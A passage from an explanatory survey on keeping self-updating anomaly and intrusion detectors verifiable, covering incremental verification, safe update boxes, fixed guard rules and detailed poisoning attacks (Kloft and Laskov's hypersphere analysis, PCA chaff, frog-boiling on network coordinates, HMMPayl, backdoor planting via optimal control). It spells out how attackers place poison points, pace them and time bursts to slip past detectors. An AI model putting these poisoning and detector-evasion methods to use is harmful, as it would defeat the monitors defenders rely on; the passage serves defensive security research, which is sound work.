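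Engineers can save time by reusing parts of the previous proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes an early approach from Cheng and Yan's *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020). That approach reuses ranges computed for an earlier version of the network, but applies only to fully connected networks and to properties of the last linear layer.

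Ugare and colleagues' own tool, IVAN, works for whole networks. It records the old proof as a tree whose branch points are splits and whose end points are the pieces the verifier proved. In the tiny network above, the tree has one split and two end points. After an update, IVAN starts with those two pieces and skips the undivided problem, which would probably fail again. It also removes splits that helped little last time and favours the kinds that helped most. If the verifier can no longer prove a piece, IVAN splits it further. The result is as reliable as a fresh proof, because IVAN recomputes every bound for the new weights and reuses only the plan for splitting.

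The researchers tested IVAN on networks with between 300 and 9,508 units, after rounding the weights to fewer digits to make the networks faster. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting the proof again on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on the aircraft networks. It saved the most time on difficult proofs, reducing one from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

Rounding changes a network only slightly, and retraining may change it more, so Ugare and colleagues also tested random changes to every weight. With changes of 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as starting again on all five image networks. With changes of 10%, it was slower on four of the five, because the old splits no longer suited the new network. They note that even the 2% change alters a network more than typical fine-tuning does. Reuse therefore looks promising for small nightly updates, but the experiment did not include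 a detector retrained on new traffic.

They also prove how far the last layer's weights can move before the old tree might stop working. The limit is essentially the spare margin in the proof divided by the largest input the layer can receive. Suppose the engineers certify the linear detector for a radius of 1 when they could have certified 1.6. The lowest score within radius 1 is 8 − 5 = 3, and the furthest point is 4.16 from the origin. If b stays the same, the certificate therefore still holds after any change in w shorter than 3/4.16, or about 0.72. Certifying the smaller radius lets the engineers make updates of this size without a new proof.

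Verification work can also be reused when the questions change but the network stays the same. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that records which combinations of splits led to a contradiction and skips them in later, related checks on the same network. This could help the company certify many thefts against tonight's model, but the method does not carry the recorded combinations over to tomorrow's model.

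### Properties that hold for every input

Engineers do not have to list inputs if they prove a property for all of them. A useful property for the company's detector is monotonicity, which means that increasing the volume of an upload, or sending it to a less familiar address, should never lower its score. The linear detector is monotonic as long as neither weight is negative, so checking the signs of its two weights proves the property for every possible upload, without a radius or a list of known thefts.

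Such a property can also still hold after retraining. If the update rule replaces any negative weight with zero, the detector stays monotonic after every update, whatever data it learns from, so engineers need to prove the property only once, for the rule. The constraint makes the detector less flexible, because it can't learn that very large uploads to a new address are safe while medium-sized ones are not.

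Neural networks don't acquire these properties automatically. The 2026 competition included fifty monotonicity problems on the aircraft networks, and four tools found a counterexample to every one. The organisers had not yet received a description of how the proposers chose the fifty, so we can't infer from this result how often ordinary training produces networks that break such a rule.

Engineers can instead train a network with the property in mind and then verify the result. A problem set called cersyve uses this approach for control systems. Its networks must satisfy safety conditions in every state the system can be in, and its makers offer training tools that use counterexamples and feedback from a verifier. But these networks have only two to six inputs and a few thousand parameters. For a detector that takes hundreds of features as input, the verifier would have a much larger space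 to cover.

Training for provable robustness can also reduce accuracy, and it leaves many inputs uncertified. The most accurate of the six image classifiers labelled about 85% of ordinary test images correctly, but the verifier could certify only about 60% against changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness scale to each pixel. Of the two networks for changes four times as large, the better one labelled only about 58% of ordinary images correctly, and the verifier certified about 35%. These figures concern small changes to test images, so they may not carry over to simple rules such as monotonicity.

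### Proving limits on the update rule

Another option is to work out, before the next update arrives, which weights are safe. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call an update method safe if the model's expected error on its original task stays below a chosen limit for every possible set of new training data, including data an attacker has chosen.

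Their method builds a box around the current weights and proves that every model inside it meets the limit. It uses bound propagation with fixed test inputs and a range for each weight, whereas the usual version fixes the weights and gives each input a range. An optimiser makes the box as large as it can without breaking the limit. The system can then train the model by any method, moving any weight that leaves the box back to the nearest edge.

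For the linear detector, suppose the engineers let the first weight vary from 2.5 to 3.5, the second from 3.5 to 4.5, and b from −6 to −4. The lowest score any such detector can give the theft at (3, 1) is 7.5 + 3.5 − 6 = 5, so all of them raise an alert. Last night's update to w = (3, 3) and b = −8 is outside these ranges, so the system would change it to w = (3, 3.5) and b = −6, which gives the theft a score of 6.5. Because the ranges are fixed, the guarantee holds after any number of updates.

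Checking a box takes at most about four times as much computation as running the model normally on the same inputs, though finding a good box takes many such steps. In tests on handwritten digits introduced in five successive pairs, the method did about as well as several established ways of preventing a network from forgetting. Of those, only an earlier interval method comes with a guarantee. In tests on larger image and language models, the researchers updated only the final linear layer.

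The main drawback is that the model is less able to learn. In one of the harder digit tests, a model confined to a plain box reached only 20% accuracy on the next pair of digits. Freezing the weights that mattered most to the old task raised this to 39% at best. When the researchers also used some data from the next task to shape the box, the average rose to 73%, though results varied widely between runs. The company's detector would have to get this data from live traffic, which an intruder can influence. The intruder still couldn't break the proven limit, but could affect which weights remain free to move.

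Bound propagation also becomes less precise in deep networks. Small ranges in the early layers grow as they pass through later ones, so the optimiser may leave the early layers almost no room to change. A deep detector might then be able to adapt only in its last few layers.

The guarantee is also an average, estimated from a sample. With 10,000 independent test connections and 95% confidence, the engineers must allow about 1.2 percentage points for sampling error. They could then prove that accuracy on the original kind of traffic will never fall below, say, 97%, but the misclassified 3% could include the theft they most need to catch. To guarantee that the model still detects particular thefts, they would have to make each one a separate requirement, as in the linear example.

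*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same approach to software agents that learn by trial and error. After every training step, the method moves the agent's weights back into a region that a verifier has certified as safe for an earlier task. Later updates therefore can't make the agent unsafe on that task, but a new task may bring dangers that the certified region doesn't cover. Both methods meet part of Hoffman's demand for certificates that remain valid while a model changes. Related work proves limits on how far poisoned training data can move a model.

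### A fixed guard around a changing model

Engineers can also let the learned model change and put a simpler safeguard around it. In one version, called the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the system most of the time, and a simple, verified controller takes over before the system leaves the region in which the simple one can keep it safe. The proof covers only the simple controller and the switch between the two, so updates to the complex controller don't invalidate the proof.

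*SafeAdapt* compares its approach with shielding, a related method for learning agents. A shield checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks unsafe ones. It comes with a formal guarantee, but the guarantee depends on having a correct abstract model of the agent's environment.

The company could add a fixed rule to the detector's output, even though the detector doesn't steer an aircraft or robot. The rule might raise an alert whenever one machine sends more than ten gigabytes to outside addresses in a night, whatever the learned model decides. Programmers could verify this rule with ordinary methods, since it only compares a total with a constant. Even if the intruder spent months raising the learned model's threshold, sending the forty-gigabyte database in one night would still trigger an alert.

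The intruder could get around the rule by sending ten gigabytes a night for four nights, or by using four infected machines. A monthly limit for the whole network would catch both, but legitimate backups would also trigger alerts, and an intruder could avoid detection by using any backup server exempted from the limit. This kind of rule also works only for dangers that someone can define precisely in advance. The company bought a learning detector because it couldn't define most of them, so the rule can limit the damage from a few known dangers but can't replace the detector.

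### How a poisoned model can pass the same proof

Suppose the company repeats its proof after every update. It requires that the theft at (3, 1) trigger an alert and have a certified radius of at least 0.5, and that neither weight be negative. The model with w = (3, 3) and b = −8 correctly passes, since the radius is 0.94 and both weights are positive.

A theft at (0, 2) is an upload of ordinary volume to a very unfamiliar address. The original detector scores it 8 − 5 = 3 and raises an alert, but the updated detector scores it 6 − 8 = −2 and raises none. An intruder who had spent the previous weeks sending small, harmless uploads to unfamiliar addresses may have been trying to cause exactly this change. The proof succeeded because neither requirement covered this theft.

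A verifier checks a model against a stated property without any information about why the model changed, so it will accept a poisoned model if the poisoning affects only inputs that the property doesn't cover. An attacker who knows the property can also avoid violating it, for instance by sending filler that changes the detector's decisions on inputs far from the certified thefts and stopping before any radius falls below the required minimum. The box of safe weights in the previous example would have limited the damage, since every detector in it raises an alert on the theft at (0, 2). But the updated detector, after the system moved it back to the edge of the box, would still miss a theft at (0, 1.6) that the original detector caught.

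The danger grows if the company takes its reference inputs from recent traffic. Suppose it asks for a proof that the model classifies every upload near yesterday's normal traffic as normal, so that small variations don't cause false alarms. If yesterday's traffic includes the intruder's filler, the proof will also guarantee that disguised thefts close to that filler are classified as normal, and a larger certified radius will include more of them. Reference inputs therefore have to come from a collection that people have checked and that the update rule can't alter.

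The company would have caught the change if it had required an alert for every upload, of any volume, to an address with an unfamiliarity of 2 or more. The original detector would have passed, because even an upload of zero volume scores 3, and the updated one would have failed, with (0, 2) as the counterexample. But to write that requirement, someone would have had to anticipate this kind of theft. The company's protection against thefts that nobody has anticipated depends on how far an intruder with a limited share of the traffic can move the model.

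## How far an attacker can shift a simple detector

Kloft and Laskov study a ball-shaped detector that is simple enough for us to calculate how far an attacker can move it. The ball has radius r, and its centre is the average of the training data. In *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) trace the problem to the design of virus and intrusion detectors, and credit Nelson (2005) and Nelson and Joseph (2006) with the first analysis. Kloft and Laskov extended that analysis to detectors that forget old data and to attackers who control only part of the traffic.

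The radius r stays fixed in this model. Engineers usually set it by hand after looking at the alarms, and Kloft and Laskov point out that an attacker could also poison a self-updating radius.

### The best place for a poison point

The attacker wants the detector to accept a target, which is a point outside the ball. Every poison point must lie inside the ball, or the detector discards it. When the detector accepts a point x, the ball's centre c moves a fraction of the way toward x. In the simplest versions of the detector, this fraction doesn't depend on where x is.

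Only movement toward the target helps the attacker. If a is the unit vector from the centre to the target, the helpful part of the movement is proportional to (x − c)·a. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product is at most the length of x − c, which is at most r. It equals r only at c + ra, where the line from the centre to the target crosses the edge of the ball. A point deeper inside the ball would move the centre less, and a point elsewhere on the edge would move it partly sideways.

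The ball has then moved slightly, so the attacker places the next poison point on its new edge. Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the displacement D, the distance the centre has moved toward the target divided by the ball's radius r. A target 1.179 radii from the original centre needs a displacement of 0.179, because the detector accepts the target once the edge of the ball reaches it.

In the running example, suppose the company keeps a separate ball for each machine and measures only the volume uploaded each night. If the infected laptop's ball is centred at one gigabyte with a radius of one gigabyte, the detector will accept the forty-gigabyte upload once the centre reaches 39 gigabytes, a displacement of 38.

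### A detector that keeps all its data

Suppose the detector starts with n harmless points and never discards any. The first poison point is one of n + 1 points, so it moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) of a radius. The next moves it by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i poison points,

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i).

Each term 1/(n + k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n + k − 1 and n + k. The whole sum is therefore smaller than the area between n and n + i, which is ln(1 + i/n). Solving for i shows that the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) poison points.

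With 1,000 harmless points, a displacement of 3 takes about 19,086 poison points. The number of poison points needed grows exponentially with the displacement because each accepted point enlarges the training data, so the next point moves the centre less. If the laptop's detector starts with thirty nightly totals and never discards any data, the intruder would need about a billion billion nights to get the forty-gigabyte upload accepted.

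Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, look at a detector that retrains in rounds, as the company's does every night. All the poison points in one round must fit inside the ball from the round before. The centre therefore moves by at most one radius per round, however many points the attacker sends, so a displacement of 38 radii takes at least 38 nights.

Sending all the points at once is also a poor plan because points from early rounds stay in the training data and make the centre harder to move later. Barreno and colleagues work out the best schedule for an attacker who supplies all of the data. To move the centre by 3, the attacker needs at least 27 points over four rounds, but only 16 over five.

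### A detector with a fixed window

Keeping all the data also makes the detector slow to adapt to legitimate changes in traffic. Suppose it has collected 99,000 records when normal traffic shifts slightly. After another 1,000 records, its centre will have moved only 1% of the way to the new average, while the centre of a detector that keeps only the latest 1,000 records will have moved all the way. Kloft and Laskov therefore analyse detectors with a fixed window of n points.

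In average-out, the version that is easiest to calculate, each new point in effect replaces a copy of the current average. The centre therefore moves 1/n of the way to the new point, however many points came before. Each poison point on the edge moves the centre 1/n of a radius, so D = i/n. The table compares the two detectors for n = 1,000.

| Displacement needed, in radii | Poison points if the detector keeps all data | Poison points with a fixed window |
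|---|---|---|
| 0.058 | 60 | 58 |
| 0.179 | 196 | 179 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 10 | about 22 million | 10,000 |

A long memory protects well against distant targets but offers almost no protection against near ones. For a target at 0.179, keeping all past points forces the attacker to add only 17 extra points. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise, since doubling the window size n doubles the number of poison points needed. However, a larger window also makes the detector slower to follow legitimate changes.

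Choosing a different point to remove doesn't help much. Kloft and Laskov show that the expected displacement is still i/n if the detector removes a random point. Removing the oldest point, as the company does, also lets the attacker advance at a steady rate. In the long run this rate is nearly twice that of average-out, because the oldest points are furthest behind the moving centre.

An attacker can still shift a detector that removes the stored point nearest to the new one, though this rule looks more promising because a new poison point might just replace an earlier one. In Kloft and Laskov's attack, the attacker finds, for each stored point, the accepted position where a new point would replace it and move the centre furthest toward the target, then uses the best of these positions. In their simulations of 500 such steps against a window of 100 points, in spaces with between 2 and 100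 dimensions, the centre always moved at a steady rate. With few dimensions it moved about as slowly as in a detector that keeps every point, but with many it moved faster than under average-out, because the stored points lie far apart and leave the attacker more room.

For the infected laptop, with a window of thirty nightly totals, a displacement of 38 would take 1,140 nights under average-out and roughly 600 if the detector removes the oldest night. The intruder would do much better to send out two gigabytes of the database a night, which would take twenty nights and need no poisoning. Gradual poisoning of this detector makes more sense for an attack that can't be split into harmless-looking pieces, such as a single malicious request to a web server.

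### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. Kloft and Laskov next assume that each new point comes from the attacker with probability v. Otherwise, the point is harmless and drawn at random from data whose average is the original centre. They use the average-out rule.

If the centre has moved by D, a poison point on the edge lies at D + 1, and a harmless point lies at 0 on average. The expected position of the next point is therefore v(D + 1), and the centre moves 1/n of the way toward it. The expected change in D is

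[v(D + 1) − D]/n = [v − (1 − v)D]/n.

The attacker's push, v/n, stays the same, while the pull of the harmless data grows with D. The two balance when D = v/(1 − v), so the expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who controls 5% of the data can expect to move the centre by at most 0.053 radii, and one who controls half of it by at most one radius.

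The attacker approaches this cap quickly. The expected displacement after i points is [v/(1 − v)] × [1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)^i]. With a window of n = 1,000 points and a poison share of v = 5%, the expected displacement reaches half the cap after about 730 points, of which only about 36 are poison. Further points add less and less displacement.

By the same formula, an attacker must send more than D/(1 + D) of all points to reach a target at D, or more than D poison points for every harmless one. For a target at 0.179, that share is 0.179/1.179, or about 15.2%.

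The company's protection therefore depends on whose traffic it averages. If it uses one ball for the whole network and the infected laptop supplies 0.5% of the records, the cap is about 0.005 radii. If it keeps a separate ball for each machine, the intruder may control nearly all the data that the laptop's detector learns from, and the cap hardly limits them.

The cap applies to the average over many possible attacks, so a particular attack may exceed it by chance. Kloft and Laskov also prove a limit on this variation, which shrinks as the window grows. For a 5% share and a window of 1,000 points, the standard deviation is at most about 0.024, almost half the cap. An attacker who can see the centre could wait until it happens to move unusually far, then launch an attack slightly beyond the cap. With a window of 100,000 points, the standard deviation is at most 0.0024. An attacker with a 5%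 share would be very unlikely to reach 0.179 with either window.

### Stopping the updates when false alarms rise

The calculation above assumes that the detector accepts every harmless point, even after the ball has moved. In practice, some harmless points on the far side would fall outside the ball and be rejected, so they would no longer pull the centre back. If an attacker sends 15% of the traffic and the detector rejects a tenth of the harmless points, the attacker's share of the accepted data rises to about 16.4%. This lets the attacker push the centre further, and even more harmless points may then fall outside the ball.

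These rejections also raise the false-positive rate, which gives the defender a warning. Kloft and Laskov analyse a detector that returns to its safe starting state whenever the false-positive rate exceeds a limit α. They prove that the expected displacement is then at most

(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α)).

When α = 0, this cap equals the earlier one, v/(1 − v). With a 5% attacker share and a limit of 0.5% false positives, the cap rises only from 0.053 to 0.058. The theorem guarantees that the expected displacement stays short of the target at 0.179 only if the attacker's share is below about 14.8%, compared with 15.2% under the earlier cap.

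The theorem covers only an attacker who makes as much progress as possible at every step, not one who holds back to avoid a reset. It also requires the harmless data to be symmetric around the original centre along the line of attack, so that a reset doesn't help the attacker.

In Kloft and Laskov's practical version, the operator switches off further updates when the limit is exceeded. This stops the attack from advancing but leaves the centre where the attacker moved it, so the operator would still have to restore an earlier version of the detector. Kloft and Laskov also suggest holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-positive rate. The company's analysts would still have to work out which alerts were false, and the detector would adapt a day late.

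### A test on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on requests to web servers. They recorded 145,069 requests over ten days at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST and used a random sample of 2,950 as harmless data. For the malicious data, they used Metasploit, a toolkit for testing the security of computer systems, to launch 69 attacks in a virtual network. The attacks came from 20 classes of exploit, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run an attacker's code.

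The detector turns a request into a point by counting the three-byte sequences in it. The space has about 16.8 million dimensions, one for each possible sequence, although about 250 directions account for 99% of the variation in the harmless data. An attacker can't simply send the best poison point, because most points don't correspond to any real request. Kloft and Laskov approximated that point by joining requests from the training data. The attacker can hide the result in a part of the request that the server ignores.

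Kloft and Laskov first considered an attacker who controls all new traffic. The detector had a window of 250 requests, and each new request replaced the one nearest to it. For every class of exploit, the attack succeeded after overwriting 2% to 35% of the window (5 to about 88 requests). The centre moved at roughly half the speed that the average-out formula gives, which they attribute to the approximations needed to build real requests.

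For an attacker with a limited share, Kloft and Laskov measured how far each class of exploit lay outside a ball around 1,000 harmless requests. They set the radius so that 0.1% of harmless requests triggered an alert. The distances ranged from 0.058 radii, for an attack on a web administration program, to 0.179, for an attack on a Microsoft web server. The formula D/(1 + D), where D is the distance in radii, gives critical shares of 5.5% to 15.2%. Their text gives the range as 5 to 20%, but the highest value in their table is 15.2%.

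These critical shares come from a formula applied to measured distances, so Kloft and Laskov also simulated the attack for the nearest and furthest exploits, using average-out. For the furthest exploit, the attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the data and succeeded at 16%. For the nearest, it failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. In both cases, the predicted critical share lies between the two percentages.

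All 20 classes of exploit were less than a fifth of a radius outside the ball. The table above shows that, at this distance, keeping all the data would hardly have slowed an attacker. Limiting the attacker's share therefore matters much more here than how much past data the detector keeps.

That limit protects a busy website more than a quiet one. Kloft and Laskov argue that supplying such a share of the traffic would probably be too expensive on a highly visible site. But the institute received only about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker would need to send about 840 a day to reach the nearest exploit and 2,600 to reach the furthest. The larger number is one request every 33 seconds, which a single computer could easily send. Kloft and Laskov say that limiting the attacker's share isn't enough protection on its own.

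They also had to choose a limit for the false-positive rate that would not keep interrupting normal operation. They ran attacks with different shares for 10,000 updates each, recorded the highest false-positive rate, and set the limit at 0.5%, five times the initial rate.

### Where the assumptions matter

Kloft and Laskov's theory assumes that the attacker knows the model fully and can choose any point in the ball, even one that matches no real web request. The caps still hold for weaker attackers.

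An attacker doesn't need perfect knowledge. Suppose someone aims at the target 1.179 radii away but gets the direction wrong by 30 degrees. The centre then has to move about 0.21 radii instead of 0.18 before the ball reaches the target. If the direction is wrong by 60 degrees, the ball passes the target without including it. Attackers who only want to make a model worse may need to know even less. *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (2016) studies an attacker who sees neither the training data nor any parameter of the distribution they come from, and gives examples of simple injected data that limit how well the model can perform.

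The assumption that harmless data keep the same centre is more dangerous for the defender. If the average of the harmless data moves m radii toward the target, the cap rises to m + v/(1 − v). An attacker with 5% of the data could reach the target at 0.179 if harmless traffic moved about 0.13 radii toward it. The attacker could wait for such a move, for example when the company adopts new software. Companies use self-adapting detectors because their harmless traffic changes, but the web experiment doesn't test this risk, since it drew harmless requests at random from a fixed pool.

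The cap also holds only if the attacker's share of traffic stays constant. Suppose a website receives 5,700 harmless requests a day, and an attacker sends 300, or 5% of the total. If the attacker spreads them evenly, the cap is 0.053. If they send all 300 in an hour when only 200 harmless requests arrive, they control 60% of that hour's traffic. With a window of 1,000 and immediate updates, the formula gives an expected displacement of about 0.27 by the end of the hour, enough for every exploit in the experiment. The company would therefore have to limit the attacker's share over short periods, because a low daily average would not protect it.

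Finally, the proof applies to a model that is just an average. One accepted point can move an average of n points by only a small, known amount, whatever else is in the data. A neural network has no such simple limit, so the figure of v/(1 − v) doesn't apply to more complex detectors. Researchers have studied those mainly through experimental attacks.

### Poisoning as a control problem

Attackers can also plan a poisoning attack on a model that has no simple formula. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat the attack as a problem in optimal control, the branch of mathematics engineers use to steer vehicles and run chemical plants. The attacker steers the model by choosing the data it learns from.

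At each step, the attacker sees the current model and the next data point, and may change the point before it reaches the model. The model then updates itself using the point it receives. The penalty at each step is a weight λ times a measure of how far the model is from what the attacker wants, plus a measure of how much the attacker changed the data. The attacker looks for a policy, a rule that picks the change at every step, that minimizes the expected total penalty, with future penalties discounted by a factor γ per step. The attacker's aim may be to reach a particular model, to move away from a good one, or to plant a backdoor that makes the model misbehave on chosen inputs.

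An attacker gains nothing by planning ahead against the average-out detector, because the point that helps most now is also best for the attack as a whole. Barreno and colleagues showed by calculation that planning ahead does help against a detector that retrains in rounds. Zhang and colleagues' approach applies to many more kinds of model, including any that learns by gradient descent.

Zhang and colleagues' attacker knows the update rule, the starting model and all the data so far, but not the future data or their distribution. The attacker therefore assumes that future data will resemble past data and plans several steps ahead, but carries out only the first step, sees what data arrive next, and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. Zhang and colleagues also describe an attacker who uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to learn a policy once, before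 the attack begins. This version can work even if the attacker doesn't know the update rule.

Zhang and colleagues prove that not knowing the distribution raises the attacker's cost by at most γCε/(1 − γ)², where C is the highest possible cost of one step and ε measures the error in the attacker's estimate of the distribution. If the data come from a finite set of possible points, this limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so four times as many observations halve it.

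This limit can be very loose in practice. The total cost can never exceed C/(1 − γ), so the limit is useful only when it is smaller than that. If γ is 0.99 and there are only 100 possible data points, the attacker would need about 1.4 million observations before the theorem gave a useful limit with 95% confidence. The experiments are better evidence that the attacks work with less data. Zhang and colleagues report nearly optimal attacks on synthetic and real data, for models that learn with or without labels. A simpler earlier method that looked only one step ahead did poorly by comparison.

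Zhang and colleagues' attacker can change every data point before the model sees it, while the intruder in the running example can only add traffic from one laptop. Their basic set-up also has no detector that throws out suspicious points, and it penalizes large changes to the data but doesn't forbid them. A company could use these methods to simulate a capable attacker against its own detector, but unlike Kloft and Laskov's proof, they don't provide an upper limit on the attacker's progress.

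## Attack experiments on network and industrial detectors

Researchers have tested detectors more complicated than Kloft and Laskov's by attacking them. Some failed after attackers added a few per cent to the traffic. Another, built for a water-treatment plant, withstood an attacker who knew everything about it.

### Tilting a detector based on principal components

Rubinstein and colleagues attacked a detector that monitors a backbone network, which carries traffic between distant sites over shared links. The detector treats the traffic volumes on all the links at one moment as a single point and uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. A few directions usually account for nearly all normal variation, such as the daily rise and fall that every link shares. The detector raises an alert when a new point has a large residual,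 which is the part these directions can't account for. It retrains every week.

The attacker wants to flood one path through the network with traffic without triggering an alert. During the training weeks, they add meaningless traffic, called chaff, to the links on that path. PCA finds the directions in which traffic varies most, whatever the cause, so the chaff turns one of them toward the path of the flood.

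For example, suppose a network has two links whose traffic varies independently, with a variance of 100 on the first and 4 on the second. The detector keeps only the direction of greatest variance, which runs along the first link, so the residual is the deviation on the second link, with a standard deviation of 2. If the detector alerts at three standard deviations, a flood that adds equally to both links goes undetected only if it adds less than 6 units to each.

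The attacker spends a week adding chaff with a variance of 9 to both links at once, and the detector retrains on that week's traffic. Its main direction turns by about 5 degrees, and the standard deviation of the residual rises to about 3.5. A flood of up to 11.6 units now goes undetected. The next week the attacker doubles the size of the chaff, and after another retraining a flood of up to about 25 units goes undetected. The stronger chaff triggers an alert on only about 7% of readings in the second week, whereas it would have done so on about a third if sent in the first.

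In the team's early measurements, published in 2008, the detector missed 4% of floods after training on clean traffic. Chaff that added an average of 4% to the traffic on the attacked links doubled this rate, and chaff that added 10% raised it to 24%. The attacker did better by watching the first link on the path and adding more chaff when it was busy than by adding chaff at random.

The week-by-week version was the most effective. An attacker who raised the volume 5% each week for three weeks gained a 50% chance of getting a flood past the detector. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) reports that such slow attacks need much less chaff than short ones and take only moderately longer.

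An operator can normally reduce missed attacks by lowering the alert threshold and accepting more false alarms. Rubinstein and colleagues tested three poisoning schemes and found that they worsened this tradeoff, so lowering the threshold would not have restored the detector's performance. In the worst cases, the detector did little better than random guessing.

Keeping more principal components didn't help, so Rubinstein and colleagues replaced PCA with a version based on robust statistics, which limits the influence of unusual values. The median is a robust statistic. If one of eleven nightly uploads jumps from one gigabyte to forty, the mean rises by about 3.5 gigabytes, while the median stays about the same. Their method applies this idea to choosing directions. They report that the new detector was much less affected by poisoning and kept a far better balance between false alarms and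 missed attacks.

The designers ran this test on their own defence, and other defences have passed such tests and then failed against attackers who studied them. Robust statistics also depend on most of the data being free of manipulation, so they suit a backbone network, where one attacker supplies a small part of the traffic, better than a detector that learns from a single infected laptop.

### Small lies about network coordinates

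In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues (2011) studied a different kind of self-adapting system, the network coordinate system. It gives each computer a position in an imaginary space, so that the distance between two positions predicts how long a message takes to travel between the two computers. File-sharing programs can use these positions to find nearby computers without measuring every delay.

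In Vivaldi, the target of the attack, each computer regularly asks others for their positions and measures the delay. It moves its own position closer to another computer's if the predicted delay was too long, and further away if it was too short. An attacker can disrupt this by reporting a false position. Other researchers had therefore added a filter that compares each report with past ones and discards it if it looks unusual. Discarded reports don't affect the computer's position or the filter's definition of normal.

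The filter compares three quantities, including how far the other computer has moved since its last report, with their values over the last 64 updates. It also compares five quantities with their values over the whole time the computer has been running. Both comparisons allow for how much each quantity normally varies.

The attack stays within these limits. When the victim makes contact, the attacker reports the victim's own position plus a small shift. At each later contact, the attacker adds the same shift again, so every report is close to the last one while the total shift keeps growing. Each attacker only has to remember its last report to each victim.

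Chan-Tin and colleagues ran the attack on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers, with 200 to 600 machines available. The attackers joined after two hours, once the positions had settled. Without an attack, the typical predicted delay was wrong by 12%. About six hours after the attackers joined with control of 11% of the machines, the error had reached 25%. An older attack that reported random positions caused an error of 23% at the same point when no filter was running. The filter therefore gave no protection against an attacker who took small steps. With 5% of the machines, the attackers pushed the error above 50% in less than fifteen hours.

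The attack's speed and effect depended on the size of its steps. It took about four hours to have an effect with 2-millisecond steps, and about two hours with steps of 5 or 10 milliseconds. After sixteen hours, 10-millisecond steps had caused an error of about 60%, compared with about 40% for steps of 50 or 100 milliseconds. The attack failed with 250-millisecond steps. The filter stopped large lies, but an attacker who found the right step size could still do serious damage in a day.

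Chan-Tin and colleagues then attacked two stronger defences. In one, 8% of the computers were trusted and took positions only from each other. These trusted computers worked out how much error to expect, and the others used that estimate to judge incoming reports. The attackers tried to split the network by pushing half of the computers one way and half the other. In simulations where attackers made up 20% of the network, computers ended up on average 2.2 times as far from the centre of the other half as from the centre of their own. The typical prediction error didn't change, so an operator who monitored only that figure would have missed the attack.

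The other defence, Veracity, assigns seven witnesses to each computer. At least four of them must find its reported position consistent with their own delay measurements. Veracity also checks how each update affects the predicted delays to seven randomly chosen computers. On PlanetLab, with 15% attackers, the two halves moved apart, and the ratio had reached about 3 and was still rising when the test ended. All the false reports passed both checks.

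These results have some caveats. The attackers could act only when a victim contacted them, though computers in a file-sharing network contact each other constantly. The team had also relaxed the first filter's limits, because its designers' settings didn't work well on PlanetLab. Tighter limits would have forced the attackers to take smaller steps, but would also have rejected more honest reports. The team tested the defence with trusted computers only in simulation.

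### Poisoning open-source intrusion detectors

BAE Systems' *THUTMOSE* (2016), a report for the US Air Force, describes attacks on detectors much more like the company's. The researchers assume an insider who knows the model and its training data and can add new training points. As in the running example, the current model must classify each new point as harmless. The detector retrains after each addition, and the researchers count how many additions are needed before it accepts a chosen attack.

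In a simple first exercise, the researchers trained detectors to recognise normal colours, each represented by three numbers. The training data contained 1,000 colours clustered around grey. To make a detector accept a bright yellow-green, the researchers had to add 545 points if it used a single average, 13 if it used a separate average for each cluster of data, and 6 if it used a hidden Markov model, which learns how likely one value is to follow another. More complicated models can therefore be much easier to poison than a simple average, at least on these data.

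The researchers then attacked HMMPayl, an open-source detector that uses several hidden Markov models to learn which byte sequences are normal in web traffic. They trained it on traffic from a 1999 dataset and tried to make it accept attacks it had flagged. They built each poison point by combining rare bytes from the attack with common bytes from normal traffic until the detector stopped raising an alert.

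With 500 training points, the median attack needed 21 poison points, or 4.2% of the original training set, and the average was 7.3%. Some attacks needed only one point, while the hardest needed 254, or 50.8%. An earlier set of attacks was much easier to hide, needing no more than 0.1% of the training set for a single piece of attack traffic. But most of those attacks were the same two bytes repeated many times, so the researchers switched to a more varied collection.

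As with Kloft and Laskov's fixed window, the number of poison points the attacker needed grew in proportion to the amount of training data. Extra data therefore make poisoning harder, but less so if they come from a busier network, where the attacker can also hide more traffic.

The researchers had little success against McPAD, another open-source detector of web attacks. It counts pairs of bytes at several spacings and combines multiple models, each of which draws a boundary around normal traffic. The researchers often made the chosen attack look more normal, but the score that McPAD required for normal traffic rose at least as fast. They had little more success when they reduced McPAD to a single model, so combining models can't be the main reason it resisted.

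BAE Systems describes McPAD as relatively secure, which slightly overstates the evidence. The method the researchers designed for this kind of model worked on colours but not on network data, so they used general-purpose searches instead, which may have missed a successful attack.

The figures for HMMPayl may also overstate the danger. The researchers generated the poison as lists of bytes and fed them directly to the model, without checking that a real web server would accept them as requests. They also added no legitimate traffic between poison points, though such traffic would have weakened the poison's effect.

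### A water-treatment plant that resisted

In an industrial plant, sensors report water levels, flows and pressures to a controller, which opens valves and starts pumps. An attacker who makes a full tank's sensor report a low level can get the controller to keep filling the tank until it overflows. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Moshe Kravchik and Asaf Shabtai tested whether an attacker could first train the plant's detector to accept such a false reading.

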